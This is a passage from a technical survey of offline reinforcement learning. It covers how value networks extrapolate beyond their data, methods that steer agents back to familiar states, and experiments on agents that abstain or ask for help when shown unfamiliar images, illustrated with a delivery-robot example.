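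Some of the improvement may come from familiar states, because the agent adjusts its action at every step. The policies in this test were trained to imitate logged actions, with more weight on better ones. The same paper shows that this training method makes poor use of the value function. On a simulated walking task with IQL values, it scored 99, while a method that trained the policy directly to choose actions with higher values scored 191 using the same values. Adjusting actions during a run may partly just make up for this weakness in training.

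The size of the shift also had to suit the task. β was 0.0003 in the kitchen and 1 for two of the running and walking tasks. Someone can find a good value by trying a few in simulation, but a robot alone in an unfamiliar street can't safely do the same.

The other remedy is to collect broader data, so that fewer states are new. Park and colleagues had expert policies collect data with varying amounts of random noise added to their actions. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the recorded actions got worse. Li and colleagues found that broad data has a drawback when the reward is wrong. On hopper data from many different policies, ATAC scored 101 with the true reward but between 48 and 77 with the wrong ones. An agent can stay within broad data in many ways, and it depends on its reward to choose a good one.

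### A test on an expert's states

An appendix to *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* compares two methods on the same fixed set of states, whereas the evaluation error in Park's study depends on which states each policy visits. The experimenters trained half-cheetah policies on data from mediocre behaviour, then compared the policies' actions with an expert's at states from the expert's runs. Most of these states should be unfamiliar to the policies.

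| Training data | Method | Action error on expert states | Score when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | One-step flow | 0.458 | 63.8 |
| Partly trained policy | Diffusion Q-learning | 0.462 | 51.1 |
| Replay data from training | One-step flow | 0.560 | 51.2 |
| Replay data from training | Diffusion Q-learning | 0.582 | 47.8 |

Diffusion Q-learning, the older method, builds each action in several steps. The newer method had a smaller error on both datasets, by about 1% and 4%, which the paper presents as evidence that it generalises better to unfamiliar states. However, the differences are small and reported without error bars. They also don't match the gains in score, since the large gain of almost 13 points came on the dataset where the error improved less.

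Both methods' actions were also far from the expert's. If the error is an average over the joints, an error of 0.458 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.68 on commands that range from −1 to 1. The test doesn't include a simple reference, such as a policy that always outputs the same action, so it is hard to know how much of the expert's behaviour either policy had learned. A slow runner may never reach the expert's states, which could explain why the error is such a poor guide to the score.

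### How value networks extrapolate

A value network gives some guidance beyond its data because it extends the patterns it learned. Many value networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear, and according to *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), they become linear functions when the input is very large.

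Suppose a network is trained on driving speeds up to 2 metres per second and learns that the value rises by 3 for each extra metre per second. If the last linear piece keeps that slope, the estimate at 2.5 metres per second may be quite reasonable. At 10 metres per second, the estimate would be 24 higher than at 2, even if the robot would crash. If the value had been falling at the edge of the data, the network would have predicted a very low value at 10, with equally little evidence. Far from the data, the estimate can be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the slope the network learned at the edge of the data.

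The same paper links this behaviour to runaway training. In an ordinary network, the values at data points and at extreme points are strongly connected, so raising one also raises the other. The higher value at an extreme point can then enter the next training target and push the estimates up again. Layer normalization weakens this connection by rescaling each layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, so a very large input no longer produces very large internal signals. On a simulated walking task, layer normalization kept Q-learning stable.

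The effect on the final value follows from a short inequality. If ψ(s, a) stands for the normalised signals in the last hidden layer and w for the weights that turn them into a value, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s, a)‖

Normalisation limits the size of ψ, which also limits the value, even for an action that never appears in the data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) demonstrates this with a toy problem in which networks with and without normalisation learn to predict a point's distance from the origin, using only points within a small circle. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's predictions kept growing, while the normalised network's levelled off.

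A limit on the size of the values doesn't make them low or put them in a sensible order. If the limit is 20, the network can still give swerving a value of 12 and braking a value of 3 in u, as before. Normalisation can also weaken the guidance that Park's methods rely on. In a network with one normalised layer, as the state moves further in a fixed direction, its contribution to the signals grows while the action's stays the same size. Rescaling then shrinks the action's share, and the differences between the actions' values fade roughly in proportion to the distance. In an ordinary ReLU network, those differences eventually stop changing, so the same action keeps the highest value however strange the state becomes. Neither pattern depends much on which action is safe.

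Recent methods try to control the extrapolation directly. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) assumes that a network can't infer the true trend beyond the range of its data. The values of actions outside that range should therefore level off or decline, and stay below the best value inside it. The method scales up the rewards and uses layer normalization in the network. The network's outputs start near zero and rise towards the larger targets during training, but rise less for actions outside the range. *WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience to a new environment, also uses layer normalization, along with an ensemble, instead of an explicit penalty.

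de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, train the slope of the value function itself. An extra term in the training objective pushes ∇ₐQ towards the direction in which logged actions, especially those from successful runs, become more likely. Values then slope back towards the recorded actions. Inside a state like u, such a network could at least give unequal scores. But the extra term applies only at states in the dataset. In u, the network would be extrapolating the slope, and the action that was common elsewhere might be the wrong one there.

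Their main test is indirect evidence on this point. Agents trained offline often get worse when they start learning by acting, and a common explanation is that they enter poorly covered states where errors in the values mislead the policy. Agents trained with SMAC showed no initial drop on any of six tasks. But de Lara and Shkurti also found that older methods lost performance even when their dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy. They attribute the drop mainly to the path learning takes through the policy's possible settings, which may have little to do with unfamiliar states.

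### What the benchmark scores leave out

Nearly all of these tests give the agent a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Results can change when the agent has to work from images. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* averaged 92.5 on nine locomotion tasks, against 79.2 for another one-step method, but on a robot-arm task with camera images it succeeded 54% of the time and the other method 98%. A delivery robot depends on its camera, so tests of extrapolation from joint angles may be a poor guide to how it would respond to an unfamiliar street.

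The benchmarks also score total reward rather than caution. Li and colleagues trained two agents on the same mixed hopper data. One, trained by a pessimistic method called PSPI with every reward set to zero, stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test and scored 32. The other, trained by CQL with the true reward, stayed up for 802 steps on average and scored 80. The second agent scored higher because it covered more ground before it fell, although most people would probably prefer the first for a real robot on a pavement.

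When the simulated hopper falls, it loses only the reward it would have earned in the rest of that run, and it starts the next one upright. A fall doesn't end the half-cheetah's run early. The safety benchmark counts unsafe steps, but an agent still qualified as safe if its total cost in a run stayed below about 34. A policy that scores 110 in 95% of runs and zero in the other 5% averages 104.5, so it ranks above a policy that scores 100 every time. That ranking is reasonable if every failure ends with a reset, but it could be terrible if some failures injure people.

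## Simulated control: training agents to return to familiar states

State correction adds an instruction for the robot in u to head back towards states the log covers. Researchers have built this instruction into the values, the policy, or a separate controller that works out the way back while the robot is running.

### Lowering values at unfamiliar states

PessORL, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Dealing with the Unknown*, works through the values. It adds a term to CQL's training objective:

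ε · [ average V(s) over unfamiliar states − average V(s) over states in the data ]

V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions the policy takes in s, and ε sets the strength of the term. Training reduces the term, which pushes values down at unfamiliar states and up at familiar ones. To find unfamiliar states, the method measures the disagreement among five learned models at randomly drawn states, much as MOReL does with its four networks. The downward push is strongest where the models disagree and the current value is high. If two states have equal disagreement and values of 3 and 1, the state with value 3 receives about 88% of their combined downward push.

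According to the paper, this helps the agent "avoid or even recover from" unfamiliar states. The avoidance works much as it does with HALT, but the recovery is harder to derive. The supporting theorem shows that, if ε is large enough,

average V over unfamiliar states < average V over states in the data

This inequality compares averages over two sets of states. A single unfamiliar state may have a higher value than many familiar ones, and the inequality does not rank the actions within any state. The theorem is compatible with all three actions in u scoring −10, and also with braking scoring −12 and swerving −8.

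Low values could still guide the robot back to familiar states if each action's Q-value in u reflected the value of the state it leads to. Reversing would then score higher than driving deeper into the alley, because the corner has a higher value. But the training equation links an action's Q-value to the next state's value only for logged steps, and the log has none in u. As with plain CQL, any useful ranking of the actions in u therefore comes from the network's extrapolation.

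The added term might even erase an existing ranking of actions. When the policy takes the argmax, V(u) is the highest Q-value in u, so the term lowers the value of whichever action currently scores highest. With the earlier scores of 3 for braking, −2 for carrying on and 12 for swerving, training a table with a separate entry for each action would lower swerving to 3, then swerving and braking to −2, and then all three together. A neural network's outputs don't change independently, so the effect there is harder to predict.

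The proof also doesn't cover states nobody visited, because its formula for the learned value divides by the state's frequency in the data, which is zero for those states. With no logged reward to offset it, a fixed downward push can keep lowering their values. Li and colleagues found that a fixed ε made the values so low that the policy failed, so they switched to one that drops to zero when the difference between the averages is small enough.

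The experiments are more encouraging. In one, a point had to navigate two mazes. The data held about 1,000 expert trips, all with the same start and goal, while the test trips began at random places. PessORL earned higher returns than CQL and plain imitation in both mazes. This is consistent with the value estimates drawing the agent back to the expert's route, but the network may instead have generalised better about where the goal lay.

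On standard tasks with walking, running and a robot hand, PessORL's average score was higher than CQL's on 22 of 24 datasets. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot, from 51 to 85, but many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. On expert data for the half-cheetah, PessORL scored 71, CQL 80 and plain imitation 94. The team attributes this result to value estimates that were too low. The team also tried subtracting the models' disagreement from each action's Q-value, which could have ranked the actions in an unfamiliar state by predictability, but this variant scored below CQL on both datasets tested.

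Most of the states that PessORL penalises are probably very different from those a robot reaches when it stumbles. For the walking and hand tasks, PessORL sampled each coordinate from within ten standard deviations of its average. The half-cheetah's state has 17 coordinates. If the sampling were uniform, the chance of all 17 falling within two standard deviations of their averages would be 0.2¹⁷, or about one in 760 billion. A robot that has just lost its balance is much closer to its data than a typical sampled state is.

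### Practising from displaced states

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start close to the data and train the policy's behaviour directly. For a logged state s, their method, SDC, works as follows:

1. It adds a little random noise to s, which gives a displaced state ŝ.
2. It computes the policy's action at ŝ.
3. A learned motion model predicts the next state from ŝ and that action.
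4. A second model, which ignores actions, predicts where the logged behaviour would have gone from the original s.
5. Training adjusts the policy to bring the two predictions closer together.

Suppose the log shows a delivery robot keeping to the middle of a pavement, and the noise moves it 30 centimetres to the right. If the policy steers straight ahead, the motion model predicts that the robot will still be 30 centimetres off, while the second model predicts that it will be in the middle. Training therefore shifts the steering to the left. This gives the policy a preference among actions at the displaced spot without needing a reward estimate there.

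Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small map where an agent had to get round an obstacle. On the map's vertical axis, which ran from −1 to 1, every training trip began at 0.8 or below and every test trip began between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC learned to rejoin the routes covered by the training trips. CQL and BEAR (which keeps actions close to those in the log) kept taking the usual actions where these no longer worked, and mostly failed. With too much noise, the target was too far away to be a useful guide, and with too little, the policy never practised in unfamiliar states.

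SDC also did well on standard benchmarks. It scored 91.3 on medium-quality hopper data, where CQL scored 58.0, and 101.3 on a mixture of medium and expert half-cheetah data, where CQL scored 62.4. When 90% of the half-cheetah's expert data was replaced with random behaviour, SDC scored 70 and CQL 35. The results for the two-legged walker were less consistent, and CQL led by 82 to 66 with 60% random data. In a later comparison by Mao and colleagues, SDC scored only 64.7 on the hopper data and 76.3 on the half-cheetah mixture. They may have used a different version of the datasets, but the difference between the two sets of SDC scores is large enough to make the original margins uncertain.

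*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) introduces OSR, which uses an inverse model that takes two states and outputs an action leading from one to the other. Given the displaced state and the logged next state, the model outputs a corrective action, and training moves the policy towards it. This avoids having to predict the next state, which is difficult when observations are complex.

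The inverse model's training data weakens this correction. The method adds copies of logged steps with noise in the starting state, but each copy keeps the original action and next state. In the pavement example, a copy records going straight ahead from 30 centimetres to the right and arriving in the middle. The model learns to steer left only from real corrections in the log, and the copies dilute them. The effect should be slight when the noise is small. OSR's main theorem takes the inverse model as given and shows that imitating it near a logged state is equivalent to matching the next states the logged behaviour would have reached.

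A variant called OSR-v puts the correction into the Q-values. At a displaced state, it raises the value of the inverse model's action and lowers the values of the actions the policy currently takes. For example, steering left might end up with a value of 2 and going straight with a value of −1. PessORL's added term doesn't separate actions this way, because it lowers a state's value regardless of where each action leads. Pessimism can therefore guide an agent already in an unfamiliar state if the penalty depends on where each action leads.

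### Choosing a better place to land

SDC and OSR train the agent to return to states that the logged behaviour reached, even if those states were bad. For example, a robot displaced near k, a dangerous state that the data covers well, could learn to return to k. Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, addresses this by giving more weight to logged next states with higher values.

Write N(s′|s) for the probability that the logged behaviour moves from s to s′. SCAS replaces it with a new target:

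N*(s′|s) = N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s)

Here α controls how much value matters, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The aim is for the policy, acting from the displaced state ŝ, to produce next states distributed like N*. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, amounts to maximising the average over logged steps of

[ exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s) ] · log M(s′ | ŝ, π(ŝ))

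where M is the probability the motion model gives to landing on s′. Calculating Z(s) requires an average over the possible next states from s, and continuous data rarely shows more than one. The practical method therefore uses exp(αV(s)) instead, which gives each logged step the weight

exp( α · [V(s′) − V(s)] )

With α at 1 and a current value of 1, a next state worth 2 gets a weight of e¹, or about 2.7, and a next state worth 0 gets e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so the better state counts about 7.4 times as much. With α at 0 they count equally, and with α at 10 the ratio is about 485 million to one, so a few logged steps would dominate the training. Mao and colleagues found that fairly large values of α worked well but that 10 worked less well, probably because it made the training signal too variable.

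The final version uses a motion model that predicts a single next state, and it replaces the log-probability with the squared distance between that prediction and s′. The published formula appears to be missing a minus sign. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the log-probability is minus the squared distance, apart from constants. The paper instead adds the squared distance and maximises the total, which would train the policy to land far from the data. The experiments presumably used the correct sign, because the policies stayed close to their data.

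Minimizing squared distance can also give a target that never appears in the log. Suppose logged trips pass a lamp post one metre to the left or one metre to the right, equally often, and both sides have the same value. The average squared distance is smallest at the midpoint, where the post stands. If the left side is worth 2 and the right side 0, the weights above move the target 0.76 metres to the left, which may not be enough for the robot to get past.

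Unlike SDC and OSR, SCAS does not need CQL to control unfamiliar actions. On two hopper datasets, its Q-values stayed close to the returns the policy actually earned. The values from SDC and OSR diverged when the team removed their CQL penalty. SCAS also had the highest totals in the team's benchmark comparison, with one set of training settings for every dataset:

| Method | Total on 12 locomotion datasets | Total on 6 maze datasets |
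|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 810.1 | 410.8 |
| SDC | 714.6 | 289.2 |
| CQL | 708.9 | 218.0 |
| OSR | 606.7 | 185.2 |

About 90 points of SCAS's 101-point lead over CQL on locomotion come from the four hopper datasets. Recovering from a stumble helps the hopper because a fall ends its run, but a fall also ends the two-legged walker's run, and there the total gain was only about 2 points. OSR scored well below CQL, even though it was designed to help with unfamiliar states. A good total score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to recover.

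Mao and colleagues looked at this more directly by recording 50,000 states from each of several trained half-cheetah policies. They projected these and 50,000 states from the dataset onto a two-dimensional map. CQL and TD3+BC, a method that combines Q-learning with imitation, often left the area covered by the data and entered states with very low values. SCAS stayed almost entirely inside that area and mostly avoided its low-value part. Because the map only shows where the policies spent their time, a policy that never left the data would look the same as one that left and quickly returned.

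The best evidence of recovery comes from a test that added random noise of magnitude 0.5 to the actions of policies trained on the usual data, for up to 40 steps in a run. Commands in these tasks range from −1 to 1, so the noise was substantial. On three hopper datasets and one walker dataset, SCAS scored higher than CQL, SDC and TD3+BC across the noise levels and lost less of its performance. These disturbances still act through the robot's own joints, a few steps at a time, so they resemble a slip more than someone picking the robot up and putting it somewhere else.

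Much of SCAS's success seems to come from aiming for good logged states. SCAS still did well on most tasks when the team removed the part of the objective that trains the policy to maximise its Q-values. The values then affected the policy only through the weights on the landing places.

### Following the density of the data

A robot can also compute how to return to familiar states as it moves. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, tested this on a real robot arm, whereas most of these studies used simulations. A person first demonstrated a task by controlling the arm through a virtual reality headset, and a policy learned to imitate the demonstrations from camera images. The team then added a second policy to return the arm to familiar positions.

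A neural network turns each camera image into a point z in three-dimensional space. The team trained it so that moving the gripper by an action a also moves the point by a:

E(s′) = E(s) + a

Another network estimates ρ(z), the density of the demonstration data around each point. The density is high where the gripper often went and low elsewhere. The recovery action is

η · ∇ρ(z)

where ∇ρ is the direction in which the density rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Because movements in this space match movements of the gripper, the arm can use the direction as a command. If the gripper is ten centimetres to the left of the demonstrated positions, the command moves it right. The arm carries out a weighted average of this action and the imitation policy's action, with more weight on imitation where the density is high.

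The published formulas can't be quite what the team ran. The weight on the imitation policy is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + 2)/0.5))

and since a density is never negative, this weight is always at least 0.98. The recovery policy would hardly affect the arm anywhere. The density of a normal distribution is also almost flat far from its centre, where its slope at five standard deviations is about 33,000 times weaker than at one. Both problems disappear if ρ is the logarithm of the density, which can be negative and gets steeper with distance, so that is probably what the experiments used.

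| Test on the robot arm | Completed by imitation alone | Completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and drop it in a bin | 25% | 55% |
| The same, with training actions shifted by one step | 0% | 50% |
| The same, after someone moves the gripper | 10% | 70% |
| Push an object to a target | 20% | 25% |

The third test matters most here. The team placed the object where the imitation policy could normally complete the task, then moved the gripper in a random direction before letting the arm continue. The arm grasped the object every time with recovery, compared with 30% of the time without it. The samples were small, though. The first comparison used 20 trials, and if the pushing test used the same number, recovery added one success there.

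The arm's training also covered more of its surroundings than the demonstrations did. To train the image network, the team had recorded six extra runs, 1,741 steps in all, in which the arm moved around the workspace. After someone moved the gripper, it was outside the demonstrations but probably still in a region where the robot had learned how its actions moved it. A delivery robot could similarly drive around an unfamiliar street before its first delivery to learn how its wheels respond there, but it couldn't do this if it ended up on the street by accident.

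*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to offline reinforcement learning. Its method, DASP, guides the agent from states where the data is sparse to states where it is dense.

### When returning is the wrong instruction

The noise in SDC, OSR and SCAS creates states close to the data. If each of the half-cheetah's 17 coordinates receives independent noise of size β, about 95% of the displaced states lie between 2.7β and 5.5β from the logged one. The policy is trained to return from this thin shell around the data and must extrapolate to states farther away. Zhang's team found that adding more noise does not solve this, because a single action can then no longer reach the target.

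Adding noise is also a poor way to simulate displacement when the state is a camera image. Random changes to the pixels produce a grainy picture of the same street corner, rather than a view of it from a metre to the left or from the road. Reichlin and colleagues avoid this problem by using a network to turn images into positions, but their network worked in a fixed scene with a fixed camera. A delivery robot's camera moves with it, and the streets and the people on them change.

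SDC and SCAS also need their motion model to be accurate in states missing from its training data. Suppose the robot's logged trips are all on dry pavement, and the grass beside it is wet. The model might predict that steering left on the grass will return the robot to the pavement within a metre, when the wheels would actually slip and the robot would slide further away. Training favours whichever action the model predicts will land closest to the target, so it can favour actions whose outcomes the model gets wrong, much as argmax favours actions whose values are overestimated. Zhang and colleagues limit the problem by predicting only one step ahead, where models are usually more accurate. They also use an ensemble, whereas Mao and colleagues use a single model and suggest an ensemble as an improvement. Neither one-step prediction nor an ensemble makes the model reliable on a surface missing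 from the data.

In SDC and SCAS, the part of the objective that raises Q-values applies at logged states, while the correction applies at displaced ones. The correction measures how close the robot lands to its target and, in SCAS, how valuable that target is. It does not subtract any harm done on the way from the displaced state, so the harm is left out even when the landing place is predicted perfectly.

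Suppose someone has set the robot down on a traffic island. Reaching the familiar pavement across the road is worth 5, and waiting on the island for help is worth 2. Crossing at once carries a 5% risk of a collision worth −1,000, so its true value is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −45. If a policy trained to return extrapolated its training that far, it would cross. A policy that moved toward states where the data is denser would also cross, because the density is higher on the pavement whether or not a car is coming.

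In the benchmarks, returning to familiar states is usually safe. A hopper's familiar states are mostly upright, so moving back toward them usually also prevents a fall. The robot arm worked over a table with two plastic objects, and its gripper could take almost any route back without hurting anyone. Good results in these settings are evidence for returning when the agent is only slightly off course and the way back is short and clear. They are much weaker evidence for returning when a robot is in traffic, where standing still for a few seconds might be safer.

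Sometimes an agent has no familiar state to return to. The analysis of OSR-v assumes that some action leads from the displaced state to the logged next state. That is reasonable for a robot 30 centimetres off its usual line, but a car in its first snowfall can't steer back to a dry road. Slowing down would help the car, even though its state would still be unfamiliar.

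## One-step choices: when a safe option gets chosen

A delivery robot can reasonably call an operator on almost any street, including one it can't make sense of. Two groups of researchers have tested whether a trained agent will pick an option like this when it sees something new. In most of their experiments, each choice is a single step. The agent sees an image, picks an action and gets a reward, and its action doesn't affect the next image. The safe option usually gives the same reward whatever the image shows.

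Their results seem to conflict. One group found that an ordinary network chose the safe option more often as the images became stranger. The other group found that an ordinary network almost never chose it. That group needed a large ensemble and a worst-case rule to change this.

### The constant a network falls back on

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every training example because it couldn't see the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the best such output the optimal constant solution. It is the value f that minimises

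(1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If L is the squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average answer. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is each class's share of the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each.

Kang and colleagues found that a network's outputs tend to move towards this constant as its inputs become less like the training data. They tested eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as added blur, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by different customers. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some networks predicted a spread as well as an average, and their spreads grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution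 would require, so the trend isn't just that outputs get smaller.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tunes the weights to a small set of patterns that the training images share. The signals from an unfamiliar image mostly fall outside those patterns, so each layer's multiplication shrinks them further. Little signal is left near the output, so the biases largely determine the result.

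In an invented example, the last layer adds a bias of −3.5 to a signal of 4.5 for a familiar image, which gives 1. If an unfamiliar image produces only a tenth of that signal, the output is 0.45 − 3.5, or about −3. Kang's team checked the biases in real networks by setting the signal in a late layer to zero, and the outputs were close to the optimal constant solution. Their mathematical analysis supports part of this account, but only for simplified networks. In these networks, the bias depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between two classes, and matches the constant solution only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

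### What abstaining is worth

The team then gave agents a safe option, which was to abstain instead of naming an image's class. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10, has ten classes of photographs, including cars.

The first agent used a network that predicts the reward for each of the eleven actions, and it took the argmax. With squared error, the constant for an action is its average reward in the training data. For any one class that is

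0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

and for abstaining it is 0. As an image becomes stranger, the predicted reward for every class falls towards −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stays near 0. At some point abstaining has the highest score. The agent needs no separate alarm for unfamiliar images.

The second agent was a plain classifier that predicts which class is correct. Its outputs also move towards their constant, 10% for each class. But it still picks the most probable class when all ten probabilities are nearly equal, and it cannot abstain because abstaining is never a training label. On a completely unrecognisable image, this agent guesses and loses 3.5 on average.

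The classifier's probabilities do help show when answering is too risky. If the agent is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A designer could therefore make the agent abstain when p is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues built a comparison agent with a similar rule, and gave it an advantage by adjusting its probabilities on the unfamiliar test images themselves.

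On familiar images, the three agents earned similar rewards. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor and the comparison agent abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The reward predictor finished much closer to the comparison agent than to the classifier. This pattern appeared on all four datasets tested.

Much of this effect comes from the payoffs. With K equally common classes, the constant for each class is 5/K − 4, so it is −3.5 for ten classes and about −3.8 for 26. Abstaining has a much higher reward. If abstaining had a reward of −3.6 on CIFAR-10, a network that fell back on its constants would have guessed. A designer who wants to rely on this effect has to choose rewards whose averages favour the cautious action.

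### Outputs that move the other way

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first involved adversarial images, which were handwritten digits altered slightly in the way most likely to fool a classifier. These images were further from the training data than ordinary digits, yet the network's outputs moved away from the constant and its internal signals grew. The second was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blur moved its outputs towards the constant, but scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away and raised its age estimates. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore contain more of what a network responds to, which makes its output more extreme.

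Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that networks fall back on a constant mainly when the input has many dimensions, when the output is a set of probabilities, or when normalisation layers limit the internal signals. A network that takes a few numbers and predicts an unbounded quantity tends to diverge instead. They trained one to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, whereas the constant solution for evenly spread training points would be 3.

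Even a bounded output may not settle at the right constant. A version of that network whose units saturate levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single normalisation layer bounds the average output of a very wide trained network, but the bound need not be near the average training answer. These experiments therefore give much less reason to expect a safe fallback action from a robot that works from a short list of joint angles than from one that works from camera images.

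### Planning for the worst of several reward models

The experiments by Mohammedalamen and colleagues came two years before Kang's. Their agent is given an image of a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh asks for help and always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent was tested on images of clothing or letters. The team defined no correct reward for these images and only recorded which actions the agent chose.

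With a single network that predicts rewards, followed by argmax, the agent asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The team's alternative uses an ensemble of 2,000 such networks, which agree about digits and often disagree about boots. A method called k-of-N then builds a policy as follows:

1. It draws N networks from the ensemble.
2. It calculates how much reward the current policy would earn according to each of them.
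3. It keeps the k networks that give the policy the lowest totals.
4. It adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those k, then repeats the process with new networks.

Suppose N is 5 and the image shows a boot. The five networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 for answering "8", and all of them predict 0.25 for asking for help. The average for "8" is 0.42, so an agent that optimises for all five networks answers "8". The worst three predictions for "8" average about 0.17, so a 3-of-5 agent (k = 3) asks for help. A smaller k relative to N makes the agent more cautious. The method picks the worst networks for the policy as a whole, so it judges all actions by the same networks instead of using a different, incompatible worst case for each.

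The most cautious policy in the experiments was 1-of-20. The team computed it both as one policy for all the new images together and separately for each image.

| New images | Single network asks for help | 1-of-20 asks, planned for all images | 1-of-20 asks, planned for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

The large gap between the last two columns comes from averaging over images. Suppose every network predicts 0.9 for answering "8" on half of the clothing images and 0 on the other half, but which half differs from network to network. Every network then gives the policy "always answer 8" an average of 0.45, so even the lowest average among 20 networks is higher than the value of asking for help. For a single image of a boot, however, at least one of the 20 networks will almost certainly predict 0, so the agent asks for help.

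A robot on a strange street is closer to the one-image case, since its next action matters only on that street. But the 89% comes from an agent that uses the whole ensemble to make a new plan for each image. To do the same, the robot would have to carry the networks and repeat the calculation whenever its view changed. Training the 2,000 networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each of the image experiments.

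Caution did little harm on familiar images. All the policies correctly identified between 96% and 99% of test digits, and 1-of-20 asked for help on about 2% of them when it planned for one image. Most of the letters it didn't ask about, such as o, s, i and z, look like digits, so guessing there is understandable, though it may be a mistake.

### Why one network so rarely asked

The optimal constant solution also favours asking for help in the digit task. Each digit is correct about a tenth of the time, so its constant is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, while the constant for help is 0.25. A single network would ask for help on every boot if it fell back completely to these constants, but the network tested asked less than 2% of the time. Neither paper discusses this conflict, so any explanation is an inference.

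The small margin is probably a large part of it. Help beats the constant for a digit by only 0.15, while in Kang's test abstaining beats the constant for a class by 3.5. Suppose a network would otherwise predict a reward of 1 for its favourite answer, and an unfamiliar image moves that prediction a fraction λ of the way to the constant. In Kang's test the agent abstains when

1 − 4.5λ < 0, or λ > 0.22

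and in the digit task it asks for help when

1 − 0.9λ < 0.25, or λ > 0.83

If a prediction moves halfway to its constant, the agent abstains in Kang's test but guesses in the digit task. Even a perfectly informed agent should use different thresholds, answering only when it is more than 80% sure in Kang's test and more than 25% sure in the digit task. Some guesses that look reckless may therefore be close to the best choice given the payoffs.

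The agent also chooses among ten digits and only one help action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that the agent will overlook help if even one of the ten extrapolated rewards looks promising. The same selection effect makes argmax pick overestimated actions during offline training.

The other likely reason is that the network fell back only part of the way. Clothing images have the same size, black background and centred layout as the digits. A coat also has many more bright pixels than a digit, which might strengthen the signals in the network, as the scattered pixels did in the age estimates. Mohammedalamen's team didn't measure those signals, so this is a guess.

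Changing the reward for a wrong digit from 0 to −4 in the digit task would help distinguish these explanations. The constant for each digit would then drop to −3.5. A single network should ask for help often if the narrow margin was the main problem, but should keep guessing if clothing barely weakens its signals.

### Caution that a constant can't supply

Another version of the task has no help action, and the cautious choice is harder to spot. Each action a, numbered from 0 to 9, gives a reward of a + 1 if the image shows that digit and −(a + 2)/9 if it doesn't. The reward for choosing 9 is therefore 10 if correct and about −1.22 if wrong, while the reward for choosing 0 is 1 if correct and about −0.22 if wrong.

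With ten equally common digits, the constant for every action is

0.1 × (a + 1) − 0.9 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

so a network that fell back completely would score all ten actions the same. The agent would be no better off than one whose actions tie under a uniform penalty. Yet the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies shifted towards the low-numbered actions on clothing images, where a mistake costs less. The ensemble was useful here because its networks disagreed about which digit a boot resembles, and a policy that plans for the worst of them prefers small losses. On letters the shift was smaller when the agent planned for all the images together.

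In a third version, help is available only some of the time, and a signal in the input shows when it is. Asking for help earns a reward of 0.05 when it is available and about -1.22 when it isn't. On clothing images, the cautious policies asked for help much more often than the others when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and chose low-numbered actions instead.

A constant estimate stays the same whether or not a signal shows that help is available. If help had been available for half of the training images, the constant for asking would be about −0.59, lower than the −0.1 for any digit. A network that fell back completely on these constants would then never ask, even when an operator was available. The ensemble did better because the signal was familiar even though the picture wasn't. A robot could benefit in the same way from a reliable indicator that an operator was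 free.

### Data that shows the safe option is safe

The cautious agents had to learn that asking for help was safe, and they did so because it gave a reward of 0.25 on every digit they saw. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that if training tends to produce small weights, the weights behind the help prediction shrink towards zero and its bias settles at 0.25. This happens in every network, so they all predict 0.25 for a boot as well. Their digit networks had no explicit penalty on large weights, so any tendency towards small ones must have come from the training process itself.

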